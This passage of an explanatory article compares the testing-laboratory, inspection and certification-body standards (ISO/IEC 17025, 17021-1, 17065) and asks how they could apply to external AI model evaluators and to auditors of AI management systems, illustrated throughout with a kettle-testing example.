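# Accrediting AI evaluators and AI auditors: the testing-laboratory and certification-body standards compared

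## What are testing, certification and accreditation, and who checks the checkers?

Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process, organisation or person meets a stated requirement. A laboratory that tests toys and a firm that certifies factories' quality procedures are both conformity assessment bodies. In most industries, an accreditation body examines these bodies and formally recognises those that are competent and impartial. This recognition is called accreditation. The system was developed for manufactured goods, but it now covers firms that audit how companies manage artificial intelligence, and it could also cover organisations that test AI models. Which of its standards should apply to those organisations depends on distinctions that everyday English blurs.

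### The vocabulary, with a kettle

The definitions come from ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the standards in this field.

A safety standard for electric kettles might limit how hot the handle may get while the water boils. That limit is a specified requirement, which ISO defines simply as a stated need or expectation. Requirements can be detailed, like a maximum temperature, or general, like "safe in ordinary use".

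Testing means determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. For example, a technician fills a kettle to the line, boils it and records a handle temperature of 48 °C in a test report. This figure describes only the kettle tested and is not itself a pass or a fail, although ISO's definition allows the laboratory to comment on whether the kettle meets a requirement.

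Inspection means examining something and deciding whether it conforms to requirements. The inspector compares the item with the requirements when they are detailed, but relies on professional judgement when they are general. For example, an inspector at a port might open cartons of kettles, look for cracked housings and frayed cords, and decide whether the kettles are safe to sell.

Verification confirms that a claim is true, and it looks backwards. If the maker claims that a third of last year's steel was recycled, a verifier goes through the purchase records. Claims about the future, say that the heating element will last ten years, call for validation, which can confirm only that they are plausible. (Laboratories also speak of validating a method, by which they mean gathering evidence that a test is fit for its intended use.)

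In an audit, an auditor collects information about an object and assesses it objectively to determine how far the object meets requirements set beforehand. An auditor at the kettle factory might ask how the maker handles complaints, then take a dozen from the file and trace each one to see whether the fault was corrected.

ISO divides what follows these activities into three steps: reviewing the evidence, deciding whether it demonstrates conformity, and issuing a statement that it does, which is called attestation. Certification is attestation by a third party. The kettle maker can hold two different kinds of certificate. A product certificate states that the kettle model meets the safety standard. The body that issues it may rely on the laboratory's test report, plus any other checks required under its certification scheme (the rulebook for that kind of certificate). The other certificate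 states that the maker's quality management system meets a standard called ISO 9001.

ISO 9001 is easily the most common of these management system standards. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) counted 1,611,729 valid accredited certificates at the end of 2025. ISO published a new edition on 16 September 2026, and under Global ACI's transition rules (2026), certification bodies may issue first-time certificates only to that edition from 31 March 2028. *Accreditation vs Certification* (2020), from the British accreditation body UKAS, explains that the standard applies to organisations of any type or size, whatever they supply. Neither edition sets a maximum temperature for a kettle handle, so a maker with an exemplary quality system could still sell a kettle that burns people, although the system should record their complaints.

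Each issuer has its own accreditation standard, as the list that Cofrac, the French accreditation body, publishes makes plain.

| Document | What it covers | Who issues it | Standard for accrediting the issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test report | Measured characteristics of the kettle on the bench | Testing laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 |
| Product certificate | The kettle model, against a safety standard | Product certification body | ISO/IEC 17065 |
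| ISO 9001 certificate | The maker's quality management system | Management system certification body | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |

The body that issues a certificate can later suspend or withdraw it. ISO uses "surveillance" to mean repeating the checks to keep the certificate valid.

### First, second and third parties

ISO also classifies checkers by their relation to the thing they check. The kettle maker is doing first-party assessment when it measures the handle on its own bench. If it then signs a statement that the kettle conforms, that statement is a declaration. A consultant who carries out internal audits on the maker's behalf and under its control is also doing first-party work.

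Second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in the object, such as a supermarket chain that sends engineers to the factory before placing an order. ISO also counts consumer organisations as second parties, along with regulators who apply product law to protect the public. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object. Certification and accreditation are third-party by definition.

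Payment does not appear in any of these definitions. A laboratory can charge the kettle maker and still be a third party, because ISO defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority. It may still have reasons to please a good customer, which is presumably why the vocabulary has a separate term, impartiality, for objectivity about the outcome.

### Who checks the laboratory?

A buyer abroad who has the test report but has never heard of the laboratory needs a reason to believe the 48 °C figure. ILAC's *Securing testing, measurement or calibration services* (2018), a brochure from what was then the world association for laboratory accreditation, lists what such a figure depends on: qualified staff, equipment with calibration traceable to national standards, a suitable test environment, proper handling of samples, and sound procedures and records. If every buyer visited the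 laboratory to check all this, the laboratory would have little time for testing. Accreditation replaces those visits with one expert assessment, repeated at intervals, on which all the buyers can rely.

Accreditation bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, *Conformity assessment* (2017), which sets requirements for their competence, consistent operation and impartiality. Its introduction describes them as independent of both the organisations they accredit and those organisations' clients, and as normally distributing no profits. Anyone, including a consumer, can complain to the accreditation body about an accredited laboratory and expect a response.

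Accreditation applies to a scope, which is a list of specific activities. If the kettle laboratory is accredited to measure surface temperatures but not radio interference, its interference results are not accredited, however good they are. ILAC's brochure therefore tells buyers to check which tests the scope lists, and for what ranges or uncertainties. The accreditation body can extend, reduce or suspend the scope, or withdraw the whole accreditation. It can also grant what ISO/IEC 17011 calls a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory change its methods within limits of competence that the accreditation body has already confirmed. This matters a good deal in fields where tests become obsolete within a year.

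ISO/IEC 17011 still uses the 2004 definition of accreditation, which mentions only competence; the 2020 vocabulary adds impartiality and consistent operation. In the older text, accreditation bodies generally derive their authority from government, while in the newer one it can also come from contracts, market acceptance or the owners of certification schemes. Under the newer wording, at least, an accreditation body can accredit a new kind of assessor without waiting for a statute.

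Accreditation bodies check one another through peer evaluation. Under ILAC's rules, a team made up mostly of senior staff from experienced accreditation bodies visited the applicant's office and judged whether the applicant complied with ISO/IEC 17011. Regional groups organise much of this work, and the world body evaluates the regional groups. According to European Accreditation's *Global ACI Recognition*, Europe's group is evaluated every four years.

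Accreditation bodies evaluate one another, with no higher body above them all. Peers understand the work, and a national body has reason to care if a lax neighbour makes accreditation less valuable for everyone. But peers also share an interest in protecting the system's reputation, and each evaluator may later be evaluated by colleagues, which may encourage leniency. We can't tell from the structure alone which of these pressures is stronger.

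### From two world arrangements to one

An accreditation body that passes peer evaluation can sign a mutual recognition arrangement, whose signatories agree to treat one another's accreditations as equally trustworthy. The Swiss Accreditation Service's *The accreditation network* gives the example of a test report from Switzerland that can be accepted in South Korea or the United States without further testing.

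Until the end of 2025 there were two such arrangements. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran one for testing, calibration, medical testing and inspection, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran the other for certification, validation and verification. In 2019 the two organisations agreed to create a single successor. According to Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026), it registered as a non-profit society in New Zealand on 6 December 2024 and began full operations on 1 January 2026. European Accreditation reported that in January 2026 the successor had 126 accreditation bodies as full members and an arrangement with eleven scopes, including testing, management system certification and product certification. Each scope is tied to a named standard, and testing and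 calibration laboratories share ISO/IEC 17025.

Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), a letter to regulators dated 14 April, explains that the new arrangement has absorbed both old ones and that existing accredited results remain recognised without a break. Laws and contracts may keep citing ILAC or IAF while they are being revised. Accreditation bodies must switch to the new mark once it is available in their economy, and Global ACI expects use of the old marks to end on 1 January 2029, or later if necessary. ILAC and IAF remain as non-operating entities, largely to protect those marks, and will then wind up.

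The letter also offers regulators a model clause that calls for results and certificates from bodies accredited by a signatory to the new arrangement "for the relevant standard and scope". That last phrase matters because a rule that asked only for an "accredited" AI evaluator would not specify what the accreditation was for, and a firm accredited to certify quality systems could arguably satisfy it.

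The merger nearly split the system. In September 2025 the German accreditation body, DAkkS, and 40 other European members demanded changes to the new organisation's statutes and other documents, as DAkkS's *41 WTO countries demand significant changes to GLOBAC documents* reports. (GLOBAC was an earlier short name for Global ACI.) The European group said it would decide whether to withdraw if the demands failed. Lawyers for the two sides agreed on the main points by the end of November, but DAkkS attended the April 2026 meetings in Prague only as an observer. Global ACI (2026) announced on 23 September that DAkkS had joined as a full member and signatory.

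DAkkS (2026) also notes that the arrangement does not legally oblige any government or customer to accept a foreign test report, which the movement's slogan, "accredited once, accepted everywhere", tends to hide. Recognition follows only where a state refers to the arrangement in law, or where the parties to a voluntary scheme refer to it by contract.

### Accreditation, certification and licensing

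A laboratory seeks accreditation, while the kettle maker seeks certification, partly because of terminology, since ISO's definition reserves accreditation for conformity assessment bodies. The other reason is that a laboratory sells results, and its customers need to know that its people and instruments can get them right. A laboratory may also hold an ISO 9001 certificate, and may be better managed for it, but ILAC states plainly that such a certificate does not, on its own, show that the laboratory can produce accurate results. For accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, technical assessors examine the methods, the equipment and the competence of the staff for the particular tests in the scope. Certification bodies need accreditation for a similar reason, since their certificates are only as reliable as the judgement behind them.

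A licence differs from accreditation and certification because it is the state's permission to do what would otherwise be unlawful, and losing it means having to stop. A laboratory that loses its accreditation can in principle go on testing kettles if it still has customers. A certificate doesn't carry the force of law either, and ISO's vocabulary notes that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee. Governments can give accreditation legal weight, however. A law can require test reports from accredited laboratories before a kettle goes on sale, which turns voluntary accreditation into something close to a licence. A government can also decide for itself which organisations may do a given kind of assessment, with or without accreditation, and this is called designation.

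### Evaluating a model and auditing a management system

An external evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. It might give the model two hundred exercises in finding security flaws in software, run each one on an isolated computer, and report the success rate. In ISO's terms this looks like testing, and the result corresponds to the laboratory's report in the kettle example. Other ISO terms are more awkward to apply. An evaluator that works on the developer's behalf and under its control is doing first-party work, even if it is a separate organisation. A government institute that tests models to protect the public may be closer to a second party than a third. When experts probe a model by hand and then judge whether its safeguards are adequate, their work is closer to inspection, which has its own accreditation standard, ISO/IEC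 17020.

Auditing an AI management system is a different job. The system consists of an organisation's policies, roles, processes and controls for developing, providing or using AI, as set out in the ISO/IEC 42001 standard. An auditor from a certification body reads the organisation's risk assessments, interviews the people responsible for them and samples records to see whether the controls operate in practice. The auditor could in principle do all this without querying a model. In the kettle example, the equivalent is the maker's ISO 9001 certificate. Accreditation for this work already exists. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Media* page, for instance, dates the launch of its ISO/IEC 42001 programme to 17 February 2025, and the ISO Survey first covered the standard in its 2025 edition.

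If AI is treated like the kettle, ISO/IEC 17025 would apply to those who evaluate models, ISO/IEC 17021-1 to those who audit management systems, and ISO/IEC 17065 to those who certify a model or an AI system as a product. But the analogy depends on two competent laboratories agreeing on what temperature is and getting nearly the same result when they measure the same handle. It is much less clear that evaluators could agree in this way about a model's skill at finding security flaws, or that an audit of procedures can justify the trust customers may place in an AI certificate. Which standard suits which activity is therefore still an open question.

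## What does ISO/IEC 17025 require of a testing laboratory, and what does it guarantee?

ISO/IEC 17025 is the standard that accreditation bodies apply to laboratories like the one that measured the kettle's handle. It covers testing, calibration (comparing an instrument with a more accurate reference) and any sampling that comes before them, in laboratories of any size. The current text is the third edition, ISO/IEC's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017). According to LIMSWiki's *ISO/IEC 17025*, the standard began as a guide that ISO first released in 1978 and turned into a standard in 1999.

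No revision of ISO/IEC 17025 appears to be under way. ISO confirmed the 2017 edition on 18 August 2023. In February 2026 the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM, 2026) described its work on the standard to ISO's conformity assessment committee and did not mention a new edition. The inspection standard, ISO/IEC 17020, however, came out in a new edition on 27 March 2026, and inspection bodies have three years to move to it, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*.

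The requirements are in clauses 4 to 8. In the 2017 edition, ISO and IEC replaced some detailed instructions with performance requirements, so laboratories now have more freedom in how they work and presumably more to justify to assessors.

### Impartiality and confidentiality

Clause 4 requires impartiality, which the standard defines as "presence of objectivity". A laboratory may have conflicts of interest, as long as it resolves them so that they don't affect its work. Management must look for these conflicts continually, and the standard lists likely sources, such as ownership, finances, shared resources and commissions for bringing in customers. If the laboratory finds a risk, it must be able to show how it eliminates or minimises it. For example, a laboratory that got half its income from one kettle maker could keep that customer, but it might keep its sales staff away from test results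 and make sure that no technician's bonus depended on retaining the account.

The rules on confidentiality favour the customer. The laboratory must make legally enforceable commitments to protect nearly everything it learns during the work, and must tell the customer before it publishes anything. If the law compels it to disclose something, it must tell the customer, unless the law forbids doing so. A bad result therefore normally reaches the public only if the customer releases it or agrees to its release. A maker whose kettle handle reaches 70 °C can keep the report private, and the standard does not prevent it from sending another kettle to another laboratory.

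Clause 5, on structure, requires the laboratory to be legally responsible for its work and to document the range of activities for which it claims to meet the standard. That range can't include activities the laboratory permanently leaves to a subcontractor.

### Staff, equipment and traceability

For each function that influences results, the laboratory must document the education, training, skills and experience required, and then select, supervise and monitor people accordingly. It also authorises people for specific tasks, so a technician may be authorised to run the kettle test but not to declare that the kettle passes.

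The laboratory must also monitor and record any conditions that affect its results, such as a draught across the bench that would cool the handle. "Equipment" includes instruments, software and reference data. The laboratory checks equipment before using it and calibrates any instrument whose accuracy affects a result. When an instrument is faulty, staff must take it out of service and examine the effect of the fault, which can mean reviewing months of earlier reports.

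Calibration provides metrological traceability, a documented and unbroken chain of comparisons linking a result to a recognised reference. The kettle laboratory's temperature sensor might have a certificate from a calibration laboratory, which checks its own thermometer against one at the national metrology institute. That institute maintains the country's reference for temperature. Each link adds some uncertainty. The chain works across borders because the national institutes have their own arrangement for recognising one another's measurements. According to BIPM, it includes institutes from more than 100 countries, representing about 98% of world GDP.

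When it is technically impossible to trace results to the International System of Units, the laboratory must link them to another appropriate reference. This could be a certified reference material, meaning a sample whose value a competent producer has established. It could also be a clearly described method or consensus standard, provided that it is accepted as giving results fit for their intended use and that suitable comparisons support it. Rockwell hardness, for example, is measured by pressing a specified tip into metal under a specified load, so the procedure partly defines the quantity. ISO/IEC 17025 can therefore accommodate fields without a natural unit, but only once people in the field have agreed on a reference.

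### Choosing, verifying and validating a method

Before work starts, the laboratory reviews the request and must tell the customer if the method they want is inappropriate or out of date. If the customer doesn't specify a method, the laboratory chooses one. The standard recommends published methods, such as those in international standards or scientific journals, but also allows a laboratory to develop its own.

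The evidence a laboratory needs depends on where its method came from. If it follows a standard method as written, it only has to verify that its own people and equipment can achieve the required performance. If it developed or modified the method, or uses a standard method outside its intended scope, it must go further and validate the method, which means showing that the method itself is fit for its intended use. The standard gives the example of a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which a laboratory may also validate for human blood serum. A procedure that works on water could still give wrong answers on serum.

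Suppose the kettle laboratory wants to replace its contact sensor with an infrared camera. Polished steel emits little infrared radiation, so the camera may show a hot steel handle as cool. To validate the new method, the laboratory might measure handles of several materials with both instruments, find where the readings differ, and use the camera only on plastic ones. It must record the validation procedure, the requirements, the method's performance characteristics, the results and a statement that the method is fit for its intended use. If a later change affects the original validation, the laboratory must validate the method again.

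ISO/IEC 17025 requires validation to be as extensive as the application requires, but it doesn't specify how much is enough. Portail Qualité's *Guidelines for checking and validating test, calibration and medical biology methods* (2019) reproduces this requirement for laboratories in Luxembourg. A laboratory and its assessor probably have similar ideas of what is enough in an old field like temperature measurement, but they may have little to guide them in a new one.

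### Records and routine checks

Technical records must be complete enough for someone to repeat the test. Staff must write down observations when they make them, and anyone who corrects an entry must keep the original and record what was changed, when and by whom.

The laboratory must also keep checking that its results are valid. PJLA's *LF-56 170252k17 Working Document* (2024), a form that assessors from an American accreditation body use to record their findings, lists eleven kinds of check. They include testing reference materials, repeating tests, retesting items kept from earlier jobs and testing blind samples, whose true values the technician doesn't know. The kettle laboratory might keep one kettle on a shelf and measure it every month. If the readings crept upwards, the laboratory would have to find out whether the sensor was drifting or the kettle was ageing. A laboratory must also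 compare its results with those of other laboratories, through proficiency testing or similar exercises. When a check falls outside limits set in advance, the laboratory must act to avoid reporting incorrect results.

### Uncertainty and decision rules

Measurement uncertainty is the range of values that one could reasonably attribute to the thing measured. The laboratory must identify the sources of this uncertainty and evaluate the significant ones. If a rigorous calculation is impossible, the laboratory can base an estimate on theory or on experience of how the method performs.

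For the kettle, suppose that three things matter: the sensor's calibration (0.5 °C), the contact between sensor and handle (0.9 °C) and the variation between repeated boilings (0.5 °C). Each figure is a standard uncertainty, which is to say a standard deviation. If the three are independent, the laboratory combines them by adding their squares and taking the square root:

u = √(0.5² + 0.9² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.14 °C

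It then multiplies u by a coverage factor k to get the expanded uncertainty:

U = k·u

With a coverage factor of k = 2, which corresponds to a coverage probability of roughly 95%, the expanded uncertainty U is about 2.3 °C. The result is therefore 48.0 ± 2.3 °C.

Now suppose that the safety standard limits the handle to 50 °C. The reading is below the limit, but part of the range is above it. Whether the kettle passes depends on the decision rule, which states how to take uncertainty into account when comparing a result with a limit. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) describes the main options. Under simple acceptance, any reading up to the limit passes. A stricter rule sets a lower acceptance limit, and the gap between the two limits is called a guard band. The guard band is often as wide as U, so that the kettle passes only if

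measured value + U ≤ limit

Here 48.0 + 2.3 = 50.3, so the kettle fails. ISO 14253-1, a standard for measuring manufactured parts, uses a narrower band of 0.83U, under which the same kettle just passes.

| Decision rule | Guard band | Highest passing reading | Kettle at 48.0 °C | Chance that a kettle with a passing reading is really over 50 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | None | 50.0 °C | Pass | Up to 50% |
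| ISO 14253-1 | 0.83U = 1.9 °C | 48.1 °C | Pass | Under 5% |
| Full guard band | U = 2.3 °C | 47.7 °C | Fail | Under 2.5% |

The last column gives the worst case, a reading right at the acceptance limit. The chance that this kettle exceeds the temperature limit is about 4%, assuming normally distributed errors and no other information about the model. A guard band as wide as U would therefore reject a kettle that very probably meets the limit. Any pass-or-fail rule that lowers the consumer's risk raises the producer's. The producer can reduce its risk by using a laboratory with a smaller measurement uncertainty. With an expanded uncertainty of 1.5 °C, the same reading of 48.0 °C would pass under the strictest of these rules.

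UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024) adds that simple acceptance is a valid rule only when combined with a limit on uncertainty. For example, a laboratory might pass a vehicle that weighs under 2,200 kg only if the expanded uncertainty is at most 100 kg. UKAS calls a decision "worthless" if nobody considers uncertainty at any stage. Yet many published test standards contain no decision rule, and many never mention uncertainty. In those cases, the laboratory and the customer must agree on a rule before testing.

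For tests that don't produce a quantity, UKAS suggests controlling the conditions and checking the examiner. In its example, a laboratory may classify the smell of a sample only if the sample has stayed between 18 and 22 °C for about twenty minutes and the examiner achieves at least 99.5% reliability in a daily test.

ILAC argues that the people who receive a statement of conformity take the risk because they specify the rule. That is fair when a factory sends in its own thermometer for calibration. It is less convincing for the kettle, because the maker commissions the test and agrees to the rule, but someone else uses the kettle. Lawmakers can instead prescribe a rule, which laboratories must then follow.

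### The report

A test report must identify the laboratory, the customer, the item tested, the method and the person who authorised the report. It must also give the relevant dates, describe any deviation from the method and identify any results that came from another provider. If the customer supplied information that could affect the results, the report must identify that information and include a disclaimer.

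The laboratory has to report measurement uncertainty only when it is relevant to the validity or use of the result, when the customer asks for it, or when it affects whether the item meets a limit. Customers can agree to a simplified report, provided that the laboratory keeps the omitted information available.

As UKAS points out, ISO/IEC 17025 doesn't require a pass-or-fail decision by default either, so a laboratory can report 48.0 °C and leave the judgement to the customer. If the laboratory does state that the kettle conforms, it must identify the results and the specification concerned, as well as the decision rule, unless the specification already contains one. The laboratory might also give opinions and interpretations that go beyond the measurements, such as suggesting that a thicker grip would keep the handle cooler. Only staff with specific authorisation may give these, and the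 report must label them as opinions.

### The management system

Clause 8 gives a laboratory two ways to run its management system. Under Option A, it meets the standard's own requirements for document control, records, risks, improvement, corrective action, internal audits and management reviews. Under Option B, it uses a system that follows ISO 9001, and laboratories that chose this option will presumably have to adapt to the new edition of that standard. Under either option, a laboratory must still meet the technical requirements in clauses 4 to 7.

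### How assessors examine a laboratory

Assessors work through the standard clause by clause. On PJLA's form, they mark each requirement as conforming, nonconforming or not applicable, and note the evidence, which may be documents, records, interviews or observed practices. IECEx's *Checklist for Testing and Calibration Laboratories* (2018), which serves all of the IEC's conformity assessment systems, also follows the standard's numbering. PJLA instructs assessors on its form to judge the laboratory against the standard, not the checklist.

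Documents can't show whether a technician presses the sensor firmly against the handle, so assessors also watch tests in progress, which ISO/IEC 17011 calls witnessing. An assessor at the kettle laboratory might watch a boiling test and ask the technician what she would do if the room were at 30 °C. He might then pick a past report and trace it back to the raw readings, the sensor's calibration certificate and the training record of whoever did the test. If the assessors lack specialised knowledge that the method requires, the accreditation body can add a technical expert, who advises under an assessor's responsibility and doesn't assess independently.

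Assessors see only a sample of a laboratory's work. Under ISO/IEC 17011, on-site assessments may be no more than two years apart, and an accreditation cycle lasts at most five years. Between visits, everyone depends largely on the laboratory's own checks.

### Fixed and flexible scopes

A fixed scope lists each test individually. An entry might read "electric kettles, handle temperature, 20 to 120 °C", followed by the number and year of the test standard. If a new edition changes the method, the laboratory can use the new method at once, but it can't report the results as accredited until the accreditation body updates the scope.

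A flexible scope describes a field of competence more broadly, perhaps as "surface temperature of household appliances by contact sensor". Within that field, the laboratory could adopt a new edition or adapt the kettle method for toasters, and report accredited results without waiting for approval. It could not add radio interference tests, which require different skills. Before granting a flexible scope, the accreditation body examines how the laboratory develops, verifies and validates methods, and at later visits it checks some of the laboratory's changes. The laboratory must also keep an up-to-date list of the methods it uses, because customers can no longer tell from the scope alone exactly which tests are accredited.

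A flexible scope saves time in fast-moving fields, but for a while the people who want to sell a new method may be the only ones who have judged it. Because the value of a flexible scope depends on the laboratory's validation work, an accreditation body has good reason to grant one only to a laboratory with a record of validating methods well, which a laboratory in a new field won't have.

### What accreditation guarantees

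According to ISO/IEC, the standard is meant to let laboratories show that they operate competently and can generate valid results. An accredited laboratory has shown this to an accreditation body for the methods in its scope. The kettle report then provides a trustworthy figure for the kettle that was tested, but doesn't guarantee that the figure is right. Even when everyone does the job properly, a 95% interval will miss the true value about one time in twenty.

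The report also doesn't show that the kettle is safe. The laboratory measured only the temperature of the handle, and the lid may still fall off while someone is pouring. Other tests might reveal that, but only if somebody orders them.

The kettles in the shops may also differ from the one in the laboratory. Every report must state that its results relate only to the items tested, and when the customer did the sampling, it must add that they apply to the sample as received. The report remains true even if the maker picked out its best kettle for testing or changed its plastic supplier a month later. Checking that production matches the sample is a job for a product certification body.

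The laboratory isn't responsible for the limit either. If 50 °C is too hot for a child's hand, whoever wrote the safety standard is at fault. A laboratory can measure accurately against a badly chosen limit and keep its accreditation.

### A manufacturer's own laboratory

ISO/IEC 17025 allows a testing laboratory to belong to the company whose products it tests. The laboratory must be a legal entity "or a defined part of a legal entity", which can include a department of a factory. The standard adapts its definition of impartiality from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, but deletes "independence" from the list of related terms. It lists ownership among the relationships that can threaten impartiality, but adds that a relationship does not necessarily create a risk. ISO's *Quality management* (2026), a standard on managing measurement within organisations,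 notes that ISO/IEC 17025 can be used to evaluate the competence of internal laboratories.

A manufacturer's in-house laboratory has to define its place in the parent company and its relationship with the rest of the business. An assessor would want to know whom the laboratory's manager reports to, and whether the head of production could delay a report or have it rewritten. If the answers are satisfactory, the laboratory can be accredited on the same terms as an outside one, although its tests of the company's own products still count as first-party work.

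Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025 is open both to laboratories owned by a product's maker and to independent ones. There are good reasons to allow the maker's own laboratory, since its engineers may know the product better than anyone else and can test every design change within hours. But their jobs also depend on the company's success, and reporting lines can't fully remove that conflict of interest. A regulator or buyer who wants a laboratory that the maker doesn't own must therefore ask for one explicitly.

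## What do ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 17065 require of certification bodies, and what do they guarantee?

A laboratory can limit its findings to the kettle it tested, but a certification body has to generalize from its evidence. After examining a few kettles or spending a few days in a factory, it vouches for kettles it has never seen and for days when no auditor was present. According to a draft of ISO/IEC 17067, ISO's guide to conformity assessment schemes (ISO, 2025), a certificate can cover the whole object of the assessment, not only the samples examined. Much of ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 17065 therefore concerns who may decide to issue a certificate and how the body keeps checking afterwards.

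### Applying for a management system certificate

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets out much of the method a certification body must follow, from the application to the renewal of the certificate, whereas ISO/IEC 17025 lets a laboratory choose its methods.

Suppose the kettle maker wants an ISO 9001 certificate for two factories that do the same work and for a separate design office. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a set of slides from an American accreditation body, lists what the application must contain. The maker describes its sites, processes, staff, legal obligations and any outsourced work that could affect conformity. It must also say whether any consultants helped with the management system, and name any who did. The certification body then checks its own competence to do the job and looks for threats to its impartiality. If it declines the application, it must tell the maker why.

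Next, the certification body works out the audit time, which is how long its auditors will spend on the job. It has to consider the maker's size, the number of sites, the complexity of the system, the technology and regulations involved, the results of earlier audits and the risks of the products. It must record its reasoning, and it can't count the hours of translators, trainees or technical experts. The International Accreditation Forum's document MD 5 adds rules for the calculation. European Accreditation has also answered a question about the maximum permitted reduction in audit time, which matters because a body that can justify fewer days can presumably quote a lower price.

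The two factories do the same work, so the auditors can visit just one if the certification body documents its reasons and the certification scheme doesn't forbid sampling. They can't treat that visit as evidence about the design office, which does different work.

### Stage 1 and stage 2

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the management system's documents and find out whether the maker understands ISO 9001. They also check that it has planned and is carrying out internal audits and management reviews. They then tell the maker about anything that could count in stage 2 as a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement. The maker gets time to deal with these concerns, and if there are too many, the certification body may repeat stage 1.

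In stage 2, the auditors go on site to see what people do. They interview staff, watch them work and examine records. For example, an auditor might watch an assembly worker check kettles for leaks, ask her what she does with a leaking one, and look in the reject log for last week's leaking kettles.

The certification body agrees the audit dates with the maker in advance and sends it the audit plan and the auditors' names. The maker can object to an auditor if it has a valid reason, and a guide from the maker normally accompanies each auditor. These arrangements make an audit practical, but the advance notice also gives a badly run factory time to tidy up.

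Auditors can't read every record, so ISO/IEC 17021-1 calls for "appropriate sampling" without specifying a number. Suppose the maker has mishandled one complaint in twenty, and an auditor picks n complaints at random from a large file. The chance that she sees none of the mishandled ones is

P = 0.95ⁿ

For a dozen complaints, that is about 54%. She would need to read about 60 to bring it down to 5%. Real auditors do better when they know where failures are likely, and worse when the client chooses the files. Either way, a clean audit is weak evidence that occasional failures don't happen. Every audit report must carry a disclaimer that the audit relied on sampling.

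### Nonconformities and the decision

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it doesn't. One missing signature on a calibration record would probably be minor, but it would be major if nobody had investigated a complaint for a year. Several minor nonconformities with the same requirement can together amount to a major one if they point to a failure of the whole system.

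The auditor must tie each finding to a specific requirement and to supporting evidence, but may not suggest the cause or the solution. The maker must find the cause, correct the fault and act to prevent it from happening again.

The severity of a finding determines what must happen before the maker gets its certificate. The certification body must verify that the maker has corrected any major nonconformity. If it can't do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to carry out stage 2 again. For a minor nonconformity, it only has to accept the maker's plan for correcting it. The maker can therefore hold a valid certificate while it still has known minor nonconformities to correct.

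The audit team only recommends whether to certify. People who took no part in the audit make the decision, so an auditor who has become friendly with the client can't issue a certificate on her own. The decision-makers work mainly from the audit report. They can catch a major nonconformity that the team graded as minor, or send back a report that lacks evidence, but they can't see problems the auditors missed.

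### The three-year cycle

If the certification body decides to grant certification on 1 March 2027, a three-year cycle begins on that date. The first surveillance audit must take place within twelve months, and another follows in 2029. The maker needs a recertification audit before the certificate expires in early 2030.

Surveillance audits are on site but need not cover the whole system. They always include a review of internal audits, complaints, changes, action on earlier nonconformities and the maker's use of the certificate in advertising. If the lead auditor's conclusion is positive, the certificate continues without a separate decision, although someone outside the audit team must review any major finding. Review by people outside the team is therefore weaker between certification and recertification.

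The recertification audit examines whether the whole system is effective and considers past surveillance reports. If the maker or its legal obligations have changed significantly, the auditors may also repeat stage 1. The maker must correct any major nonconformity before the old certificate expires. If it misses that date, the certification body can restore the certificate within six months, once the outstanding work is complete. After that, the maker must repeat at least stage 2. A restored certificate's expiry date is based on the old cycle, so the maker gains no extra time by finishing late.

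Between these visits, the certification body can investigate a complaint with a short-notice or unannounced audit. If the maker refuses its regular audits, for example, the body must suspend the certificate, which makes it temporarily invalid. IAS notes that most suspensions should last no more than six months. If the maker still hasn't resolved the problem, the body withdraws the certificate or removes the failing part of the business from the certificate's scope.

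### The bar on consultancy

ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids a certification body, the rest of its legal entity and any company it controls from offering management system consultancy to anyone. A consultant who designed a complaints procedure, for example, is a poor judge of whether it works. Someone who has advised a client may not take part in auditing it for two years afterwards. Auditors also may not propose solutions, because they would be auditing their own advice the next year.

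ISO/IEC 17065 has similar rules for product certifiers, as IAS's *ISO/IEC 17065 Sample Checklist* (2021) sets out. The certifier may not design, make, install, distribute or maintain the products it certifies, or act as a consultant to its clients. If the scheme includes an assessment of the client's management system, the certifier may not advise on that system or carry out the client's internal audits. It also may not suggest that certification would be quicker or cheaper with a particular consultant. But the standard is less strict than ISO/IEC 17021-1 about former consultants. The certifier decides how long they must stay out of decisions about a product they worked on, and a fixed two-year period applies only to handling the client's complaints and appeals.

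A product certifier must also have a mechanism to safeguard its impartiality, such as a committee on which no single interest predominates. If top management ignores the committee's advice, the committee may go to the accreditation body or the authorities. But neither standard stops clients from choosing and paying their certifier.

### Witnessed audits

Accreditation bodies witness certification bodies at work, as they do laboratories, by sending an assessor with an audit team to a client. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1 the assessor is an observer, so the certification body and the client agree to her presence beforehand, and she may not influence the audit. At the kettle factory, she would judge whether the auditor asked for enough complaint files, understood them and graded the faults correctly, not how the maker handles complaints.

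Another IAF document, MD 17, covers how many audits an accreditation body should witness. The accreditation body can witness only a small share of audits, and everyone present knows that its assessor is watching. A witnessed audit is therefore good evidence of what an audit team can do, but weaker evidence of how it usually works.

### What a management system certificate guarantees

The American National Standards Institute's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* argues that without a common framework for competence, companies could get vastly different audit outcomes depending on who audited them. ISO/IEC 17021-1 therefore requires everyone involved to be competent, including the people who review applications and reports. Additional standards define competence for particular fields, as ISO/IEC 42006 does for AI management systems.

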